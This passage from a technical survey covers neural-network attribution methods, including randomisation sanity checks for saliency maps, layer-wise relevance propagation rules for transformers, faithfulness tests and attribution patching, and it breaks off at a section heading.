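The methods tested included the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, along with two that work differently. One of these, guided backpropagation, passes the gradient back from the output to the pixels but changes the rule at every ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive, and otherwise sets it to zero.

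Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter *k* produces a feature map *A*ₖ showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over each feature map to get a weight αₖ, and then computes

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ).

The result is coarse, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation heatmap to add detail.

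Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v3 network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back to the first layers. They recomputed the heatmaps after each step. They did the same with a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, both trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and left the trained weights in the others.

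They compared the old and new heatmaps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. For the photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two heatmaps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient heatmaps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

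The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the weights were randomised. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. In a similar network trained to estimate age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable heatmaps for trained and completely random weights.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the correlation between the absolute values of the scores stayed high. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

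In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they reached over 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. Such a network can only memorise its training images. It does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps for them should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM heatmaps did differ. The guided backpropagation heatmaps changed visibly this time but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to recognise. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these heatmaps for legitimate explanations.

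### Why the input's shape survives

Methods that multiply by the input can give similar heatmaps after the weights are randomised because black pixels, which have a value of zero, score zero under any network. For example, if an image has four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1) and two networks have gradients (3, −2, 1, −4) and (−1, 5, −2, 3), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, −4) and (0, 0, −2, 3). Both heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1, but it is −1 when the signs are included. A display that shows only the size of each score will therefore always show the shape of the bright region.

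In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured this effect for integrated gradients, in reply to a workshop paper that had compared only absolute values, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and the heatmaps are all zero at those pixels, which inflates their rank correlation. Even two lists of random positive numbers correlate at over 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation between heatmaps from trained and randomised networks fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the image by two unrelated random vectors gives 0.42, so multiplication by the image is enough to explain the remaining correlation. With signs included, the correlation was zero.

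Integrated gradients therefore does respond to the weights, and Sundararajan and Taly are right that the original comparison hid this. But they also accept that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that displays need more work. A written explanation that describes only which region is bright has the same problem, because it would be much the same for the trained network and the random one.

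Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its heatmaps need another explanation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) provides one. It starts with a network that has a single convolutional layer and random weights. Let *y* be a patch of the image, *w* a filter, and *v* the weight that connects the filter's output at that patch to the class logit. If *w* · *y* is positive, the filter is active and adds *v* · *w* to the gradient at that patch.

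A filter that is active on a patch tends to resemble it, so the average of all active filters points in the direction of *y*. In the ordinary gradient, *v* is negative as often as positive, so these resemblances cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation throws away the negative values of *v*. If the random weights have mean zero and standard deviation *c*, the average contribution of a filter becomes

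average of max(0, *v*) · *w* · [1 if *w* · *y* > 0, else 0] = (*c*² / 2π) · *y* / ‖*y*‖.

This is a scaled copy of the patch and is the same for every class. Summing these copies over all patches roughly reproduces the image. The averaging works well because the patches are small. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units.

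Training changes which patches reach the heatmap. The first filters of a trained network mostly respond to edges, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background, so the heatmap shows a clean outline of the object. This outline looks like a good explanation, but it hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, labelled it "busby". The gradient heatmap changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation heatmap hardly changed. Randomising VGG-16's final fully connected layers also made little difference to the guided backpropagation heatmap, whereas randomising the first layer made it blurry.

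That last result conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues' report that nothing changed even when every layer was random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the heatmaps for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers changed. In the paper's own runs, guided backpropagation still ignored the later layers. The corrected finding is narrower but still serious, because the heatmap reflects the learned early filters but almost nothing of how the later layers turn the filters' output into a class.

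Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in several methods that pass back mainly positive contributions, including common variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. Passing scores back through a layer means multiplying them by a matrix, and repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries makes different starting scores converge. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its score to the matching unit below and one third to the other. The starting scores (1, 0) become (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44), then (0.52, 0.48). Starting from (0, 1), which represents the opposite class, gives almost the same result after three layers, (0.48, 0.52). On a photograph of a cat and a dog, one of these variants produced nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

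DeepLIFT was the only method with modified rules to pass, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. Newer methods can still fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) finds that heatmaps from SplitLRP, one of the methods it proposes, barely change when the last three layers of VGG-16 are randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Heatmaps from two of the paper's other methods changed more than those from any of the established methods it tested.

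### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the outcome of the randomisation test. Because an MNIST image contains only a digit, a random network may respond to that digit, and the correct heatmap for a trained network also highlights it. The two heatmaps would then match even if the attribution method were perfect.

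They therefore built tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and both objects for the random one, so both methods pass the randomisation test on these tasks.

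This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is consistent with Nie and Sixt's findings, because training on such a task can change the early filters, and guided backpropagation responds to those. The comparison also relies on looking at example heatmaps. A developer with an ordinary classifier still doesn't know whether the network or the image produced the outline.

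*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to randomising weights from the output layer downwards. This leaves the lower layers intact at first, and if they don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't use it, whatever their weights. A faithful heatmap must therefore give that pixel a score near zero before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times those in the other. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

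Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, much like the residual stream of a transformer. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, and found that the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. A heatmap that changed completely would be wrong here, because the network had changed only a little.

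Their other objection is to the similarity measure, SSIM. They prove that random noise gives the lowest expected SSIM, as long as the two heatmaps aren't expected to correlate negatively. A noisy method therefore looks more sensitive to the weights than a clean one, and gradients in deep ReLU networks are very noisy. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how far measures can disagree. After complete randomisation, one of its heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, a clear failure by that measure, but the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

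Whether a method passes also depends on the threshold. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, randomised one layer at a time in five networks, using 900 ImageNet images. All seven methods passed, including guided backpropagation. But the paper counted any average SSIM below 0.99 as a pass, and the scale it relied on rates 0.95 to 0.99 as "good" similarity. Guided backpropagation's scores also varied widely between networks and were lowest on VGG-16 and two ResNets.

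Binder and colleagues also point to a conflict with deletion tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation and so have a stake in the result, but it still needs explaining. Blurring the outlines of objects may lower the prediction whatever the network's later layers do. A method could then find important regions in most photographs without tracking how the network reached its decision. Comparing these methods with a plain edge detector on the same deletion test would help to settle this.

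*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends guided backpropagation and similar methods by arguing that their heatmaps represent the input information used in a decision, not a score for each input. It also notes that the heatmaps have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. If this argument is right, the heatmaps may still be useful, but they can't support a sentence such as "the bold type contributed most", which needs a score for each input.

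### What a pass or a failure establishes

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has an effect, but that nobody should use it to rank methods that pass. Before counting an unchanged heatmap as a failure, an experimenter should check that the network's output changed. If it did, the heatmap can't explain the difference between the two networks, though it may still correctly show features that both use.

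Passing a test establishes much less than failing one, because a method can pass and still produce worthless heatmaps. A method that used the weights only to seed random noise would do this, since its heatmaps would change completely with every new set of weights. So would a method that reversed the sign of every correct score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, the signed scores from integrated gradients respond to the weights but can still be zero for an input the output depends on, as in the min network.

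A completely random network can also be too easy a comparison. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test to 565 images. Two of the methods switch image regions on and off, but the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on those regions, so their heatmaps were blank. The paper counts this as zero similarity. Blank heatmaps are correct for a network that ignores its input, but they provide little evidence about heatmaps for trained networks.

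### Randomised language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the tests to text, and Binder and colleagues cite it for the finding that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change. No weight-randomisation test of token heatmaps on a language model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

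The closest recent experiment tested descriptions of a language model's internal features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each sampled feature based on texts that activated it. To score a description, the researchers gave it to Llama with texts in which some tokens were marked, and asked whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

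For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control condition, where a token received a new random embedding each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

A description such as "the word *because*" could be accurate for a feature in a random model, since those features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. They did not become more abstract in later layers, as features in the trained models did. A high score therefore shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running such methods on a randomised model as well, so that researchers can see how much of a score comes from training.

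## Propagating relevance back through a language model

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes the output it explains, such as the logit for "helpful", and passes this number backwards through the network as relevance. Each unit splits the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, until the relevance reaches the input. Sixt and colleagues found that some LRP variants barely respond to a network's upper layers, because they pass back mainly positive contributions. The variants for language models usually pass back negative contributions too, so that result doesn't necessarily apply to them.

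LRP's main principle is conservation, which means that the total relevance stays the same in every layer:

Σᵢ Rᵢ (lower layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (upper layer) = output.

The scores of the inputs therefore add up to the output, which amounts to completeness with a baseline whose output is zero.

In a linear layer, unit *j* computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The basic rule, known as the ε-rule, gives each input a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what it added to zⱼ:

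Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] · Rⱼ,

where ε is a tiny number with the same sign as zⱼ that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ and the input is (3, 2). The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so z is 4. If z is also the network's output, the relevance is 4 and the inputs receive 6 and −2. If a further layer doubles z, the relevance is 8 and they receive 12 and −4. Adding a bias of 1 to the original unit raises the output to 5, and the bias takes the extra 1. Conservation then holds only if the bias counts as an input. A ReLU, which has one input and one output, passes its relevance on unchanged.

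These rules explain why, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed, basic LRP matches gradient times input in a ReLU network. Suppose that the relevance of unit *j* equals zⱼ times gⱼ, the slope of the output with respect to zⱼ. Ignoring ε, the two zⱼ's cancel and

Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ,

which is the input times its own gradient. The supposition is true at the output, where the slope is 1, so it is true in every layer below. Basic LRP therefore also gives (0, 0) and (0, 2) in the two small networks. In the first of these, a bias absorbs all the relevance, so LRP conserves the total and still gives nothing to the two inputs that raised the output.

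### Three operations that break the basic rules

Transformers contain operations that neither gradient times input nor the basic LRP rules handle well. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives new rules for two of them, products and the softmax, and keeps an existing rule for a third, normalisation.

To compute attention, the network first gives each token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw attention score. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which multiply the values. Both factors in each of these products depend on the input, so gradient times input counts the result twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, it gives 6 to each factor, a total of 12. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor, so each gets 3. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same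 answer.

Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). Doubling both inputs would leave the outputs unchanged, so the gradient times input scores for each output must add up to zero. The scores for the first output are 0.54 and −0.54, and all its relevance disappears. AttnLRP avoids this by keeping the rule of an earlier method, CP-LRP, which treats the divisor as a constant. The first input then receives all the relevance of the first output.

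The softmax is harder to handle because its outputs aren't zero when its inputs are. With *N* inputs of zero, each output is 1/*N*, as if the function had a hidden bias. If sᵢ is the *i*-th output and Rᵢ the relevance arriving there, AttnLRP gives the *i*-th input

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ),

and the hidden bias absorbs the rest. For raw scores of (2, 0), the attention weights are (0.88, 0.12). If relevance of (1, 0) arrives, the first score receives 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second receives 0, and the bias takes 0.76.

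Some earlier methods enforced conservation by dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs. In this example the second score would get 0.38 even though its value is zero. The next step backwards would divide 0.38 by roughly zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tested this on a question about a text on Mount Everest, relevances grew as large as 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise. With AttnLRP the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

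CP-LRP avoids the problem by treating the attention weights as constants too, so that relevance flows only through the values. But a token then gets no credit for directing attention. When a model answers "How high did they climb in 1922?", for example, the token "1922" may matter mostly because it helps the model find the right sentence, and CP-LRP misses that contribution.

AttnLRP has many rules but is easy to run. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that it is equivalent to gradient times input with a modified gradient, which standard software can compute in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses such a formulation for forecasting models, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) also adopts AttnLRP's rules.

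### AttnLRP against attention rollout and other methods

Attention rollout is a simpler way to get a heatmap from a transformer. It averages the attention weights in each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers:

rolloutₖ = (I + Aₖ) · rolloutₖ₋₁,

where Aₖ is the average attention matrix of layer *k*. The formula contains neither the values nor the output. The heatmap for "helpful" would therefore be identical to the heatmap for "unhelpful", and a token that received a lot of attention would score highly even if its value vector were zero.

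Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They replaced tokens with a neutral value, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the reverse order. If a heatmap is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two confidence curves.

| Method | Classifying film reviews | Predicting the next word on Wikipedia |
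|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Plain rollout did worse than random scores on both tasks. Integrated gradients may have been at a slight disadvantage because the researchers averaged over only 20 steps, which is at the low end of the usual range.

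AttnLRP also scores internal units. Achtibat and colleagues used it to find neurons in the Phi-1.5 model that contributed to completing "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of these neurons was most active on sentences about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. This shows that changing the two neurons can change the output. It is weaker evidence of how much the first neuron contributed to "Arctic", because the amplified neuron may have caused most of the change.

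*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds that AttnLRP's product rule depends on how a program groups its multiplications. For example, if a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6. Shapley values would give 8 to each. The researchers built two small attention networks without a softmax that computed the same function but grouped their matrix multiplications differently. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between its two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them, and it isn't clear how much the problem matters in practice.

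They also compared the scores with the effect of deleting one token at a time in the language model BERT. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, and most of CP-LRP's advantage came from the middle and later layers. They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. The rule relies on the local slope, which may not accurately predict the effect of removing a token entirely.

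However, single deletions are a questionable standard. On longer reviews, You and colleagues also removed tokens cumulatively in order of their scores. The gap between the two removal orders was 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, but only 3.14 for the scores from single deletions. In a long review many words express the same opinion, so removing one of them changes little, as in the min(1, x₁ + x₂) network. A method that matched single deletions perfectly would also miss the combined effect of these words.

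### Relevance for token positions

A transformer needs information about word order because attention otherwise treats its input as an unordered set. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Others, including the Llama models, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AttnLRP and its predecessors assign no relevance to positions. The paper's method, PE-LRP (also called PA-LRP), treats each input as a token together with its position.

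For added position vectors, PE-LRP applies the ε-rule to the sum. If one coordinate of the embedding is 3, the same coordinate of the position vector is 1 and the relevance is 4, the token receives 3 and the position receives 1. Leaving out the position would lose a quarter of the relevance. For rotations, PE-LRP gives the position half the relevance of the rotated query plus half the relevance of the rotated key. It does this separately in each layer, then adds up the positive parts of all the token and position scores. Because it drops the negative parts, the final scores no longer sum to the output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

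Bakish and colleagues tested PE-LRP on several Llama models by masking tokens in order of relevance. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 trained to classify film reviews, PE-LRP scored 6.52 on an error measure, 14.5% lower than AttnLRP's 7.63. The reduction was about 7.7% for LLaMA 3 on multiple-choice questions and about 3% on next-word prediction. The paper also reports a 51.41% improvement for TinyLlama, but this figure matches the result for a variant that uses only the position scores. The full method improved by 39% on that test and was slightly worse than AttnLRP on another.

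The position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of these tests, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that positions carry an important signal. The rule for rotations could also explain this result, because it always gives the position half of the relevance of the query and key, whether or not moving the token would change the output. A token that strongly affects attention will therefore get a high position score even if its position doesn't matter. The method's gain over AttnLRP also depends on keeping separate scores for each layer. Without them, its result on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759 on one measure, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

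A position score is thus weak evidence that "the classifier prefers bold text at the start". Moving the bold phrase would test this better. Even so, other researchers have begun to use PE-LRP to guide the explanations that models write.

### Correcting the gradient directly

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) correct the gradient. They count biases as inputs and check whether the output equals the sum of each input multiplied by its gradient. It does in a ReLU network, because the network is linear near almost any input. It can fail to in a transformer, because multiplying activations together doubles the sum and normalisation cancels it.

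LibraGrad corrects this by changing only the backward pass. It treats attention weights and the divisors in normalisation layers as constants, so gradients don't flow through them. Some transformers also multiply two parallel branches outside attention, and LibraGrad halves the gradient of each branch. For attention, the result resembles CP-LRP because all the relevance passes through the values. AttnLRP also sends relevance to the queries and keys, but this makes it rely on the softmax rule.

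Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on image models, using four datasets and hiding the most important regions first. The correction raised the average score of gradient times input only from 37.0 to 38.1 (higher is better, and random attributions get 26.9), and it lowered the score on medical X-rays. A method that sums gradient times input over all the layers improved much more, from 48.1 to 62.8, while AttnLRP scored 40.6.

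Restoring completeness therefore gave large gains only in methods that also use the internal layers. This fits the first small network, where LibraGrad would assign the whole output to the bias and nothing to the inputs. The results may not carry over to text, because Achtibat and colleagues found that gradients cause much more visible noise in image transformers than in language models.

### Scoring heatmaps by removing words

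Most of the evidence for these methods comes from removing or masking parts of the input, which can leave the model with text unlike its training data. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often this happens with two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on the classification task and one trained to follow instructions. They counted a text as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences.

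Replacing important words with a mask token made the text unusual in 93% to 99% of cases for the instruction-following model, but in at most 0.5% for the fine-tuned model. The same test can therefore be reasonable for one model and nearly meaningless for another, and it is hardest to trust for the general-purpose models that people most often ask to explain themselves.

As an alternative, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the important words. If the classifier labeled a review as positive, they masked the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and had the editor fill the gaps to make the review negative. If the label didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A better attribution method should need fewer changes to change the label. Only 1% to 11% of the rewritten texts were unusual for the instruction-following model,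 depending on the editor and attribution method.

When the researchers chose tokens by the size of the gradient, one of the editors had to edit an average of 33.5% of the tokens in short film reviews to change the fine-tuned model's label. The average was 40.5% with gradient times input, 44.6% with random choice, and 45.7% with integrated gradients. The comparison is somewhat unfair to integrated gradients because the researchers used only five steps. On news articles, all the methods were close to random.

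A method that simply highlighted emotional words would probably do well on the rewriting test with film reviews, whatever the model relied on. The editor is given the target label, and words like "wonderful" are easy to turn into their opposites. A planted cue such as bold text would make the test more informative, because the words the model relies on would then differ from the plausible ones.

Another way to avoid completely blank inputs is to remove words at random. Soft perturbation does this using each word's score, which lies between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps each word with probability equal to its score and measures how well the kept words preserve the model's output probabilities. The comprehensiveness test instead removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output probabilities change.

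*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these tests can favour a method merely because its scores are higher on average. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2), and another gives the squares of these numbers, (0.81, 0.64, 0.25, 0.04). Both rank the words identically, but the first has an advantage in both tests. The sufficiency test keeps 2.4 words on average for the first method and 1.74 for the second, and the comprehensiveness test removes more words for the first.

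Huang and Chan remove this advantage by raising the scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where *m* is the number of words. In the example, squaring the first method's scores gives exactly those of the second, so the two methods now receive the same result. Repeating the test for many values of π also shows whether a few words are enough to preserve the output or whether the evidence is spread across the text.

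They applied the corrected tests to Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. Their attribution method, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction ensures that all methods keep the same amount of text, though that text may still be unlike the model's training data. It isn't needed for tests like the one Achtibat and colleagues used, which remove the same number of tokens for every method.

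In their framework, the experimenter must also choose whether the model recomputes its attention weights after words are removed or keeps the original weights. Keeping them fixed mainly tests the content that words pass on, which is what CP-LRP scores. Recomputing them also tests how words affect the weights, so the two choices could favour different attribution methods.

Arras and colleagues tested heatmaps without removing any of the text. They had language models choose between two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", and checked whether the heatmap highlighted the verb's subject. This keeps the text natural but assumes that the model used the subject to choose. If the model relied on a nearby noun instead, a faithful heatmap would highlight that noun and score poorly.

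### Choosing what to explain in a generated answer

Unlike a classifier, which produces one label, a language model generates its answer token by token, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows why this matters with a translation example. A model is given the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir.", and an analyst wants to know why it wrote "noir".

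If every earlier token can receive credit, integrated gradients gives most of it to "Le chien est", since those words make it much easier to predict what comes next. If the analyst keeps these words in place but lets only the prompt receive credit, most of it goes to "black". The analyst can also explain the probability of the whole French sentence, again giving credit only to the prompt. All three heatmaps can be correct for the same model and method. Nguyen therefore recommends that researchers state which score they are explaining, which part of the output and generation process it covers, what they hold fixed, and which tokens can receive credit.

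Nguyen tested the first option on a language model's answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. The earlier tokens depend on the question, so their high scores may include its indirect influence. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such scores that the question had little influence.

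This mistake could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a model writes a summary that contains a false date, and the heatmap for the date highlights the preceding words of the summary. The developer might conclude that the error comes from how the model continues its own text. A heatmap restricted to the source document could reveal a misleading passage in the source. However, it would show only the passage's influence on the date given the words already written, and would miss any influence the passage had on those words.

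The analyst also has to choose what to compare the token with. Arras and colleagues explain the difference between the logits of two verb forms, to show why the model chose one over the other. In the translation, comparing "noir" with "blanc" (white) should highlight "black", while comparing it with the feminine form "noire" should highlight "chien", because that noun is masculine. Explaining the logit for "noir" alone mixes the reasons for choosing that color with the reasons for choosing the masculine form.

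The same choices arise when a language model labels the forum answer by writing "Helpful, because it gives a concrete fix." A heatmap for the word "fix" may highlight "concrete" and the router instructions in the answer. That would explain how the model composed its reason, but not why it labelled the answer helpful. To find out whether the bold text influenced the label, the analyst needs to explain the logit for "Helpful", preferably minus the logit for "Unhelpful", and score the formatting markers in the answer.

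Any faithfulness test must then use the same settings. For a heatmap restricted to the prompt, Nguyen recommends changing only prompt tokens and measuring the probability of the original answer, without generating a new one. Settings inside the network also matter. Some language models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In one such model, Nguyen found that integrated gradients was far from complete when the choice of experts could change along the path from the baseline. Holding the choice fixed substantially reduced the error.

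## Saturation and cancellation inside language models

A heatmap of the prompt shows which tokens affected an answer, but not which parts of the model produced it. To find those parts, researchers score components such as attention heads and neurons. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. Most neurons are in multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, the blocks of ordinary units that follow attention in each layer. An experimenter can change the value of a head or neuron without changing the text, so the model never has to process a prompt with words missing. But testing every component this way takes too long in a large model. The faster methods rely on gradients, and saturation and cancellation can distort their scores, as in the two small networks.

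### Swapping one value between two prompts

Activation patching measures a component's contribution by replacing its value with the one it takes on a different prompt. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and a second that names Beijing instead. They run the model on both and store every component's value. They then run the Barcelona prompt again with one component set to its Beijing value, and recompute the later layers. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component carried information that the model used.

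For a component *n* with value *n*(x) on the original prompt and *n*(x′) on the other, the effect is

I(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x),

where L is some measure of the output, such as a logit. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the correct next token.

The second prompt is the baseline. Unlike a vector of zeros, it gives each component a value that the model actually produces. But the test can reveal only components whose values differ between the two prompts. Swapping Barcelona for Beijing can reveal components that distinguish the cities, but not those that respond to a request for a country. For the forum classifier, the second prompt could be the router answer with quotation marks in place of the asterisks, which keeps the other tokens in the same positions.

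Each component at each token position needs its own run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion such neuron values. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n,

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. This needs two forward runs and one backward pass, however many components there are. It has the same form as gradient times input, except that it measures the change from the input to the baseline, so the sign is reversed.

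Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and then apply activation patching to those at the top. Patching catches overestimates. An underestimate is worse, because nobody tests a component near the bottom of the list.

### When the softmax is flat

The softmax saturates when one token has almost all the attention weight. A small change to a query or key then has almost no effect, although a large change could move the attention to other tokens.

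Suppose a head in the forum classifier adds 4*a* to the logit for "helpful", where *a* is the attention weight on the bold marker. If there is only one other token, the softmax reduces to

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where *s* is the marker's raw attention score minus the other token's. On the original answer *s* is 8, so *a* is 0.9997. With the query from the other prompt, *s* is −2 and *a* is 0.12. The swap therefore lowers the logit by 3.5. But the slope of the softmax at *s* = 8 is only 0.000335, so attribution patching estimates a change of 4 · 0.000335 · (−10) = −0.013, over 260 times too small.

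Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax with the swapped query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model:

Î(n) = (a after the swap − a before) · ∂L/∂a.

In the example, this gives (0.12 − 1.00) · 4 = −3.5, the correct answer. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than running the model two more times.

The slope can also be too steep. If *s* falls from 0 to −10, the logit changes by −2 but the estimate is −10. This error does less harm because activation patching will reveal it.

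The correction applies only to the softmax that a query or key feeds directly. An MLP in an earlier layer can also change the answer by redirecting a later head's attention, but the estimate of its effect still depends on the flat slope of that head's softmax.

### When two routes nearly cancel

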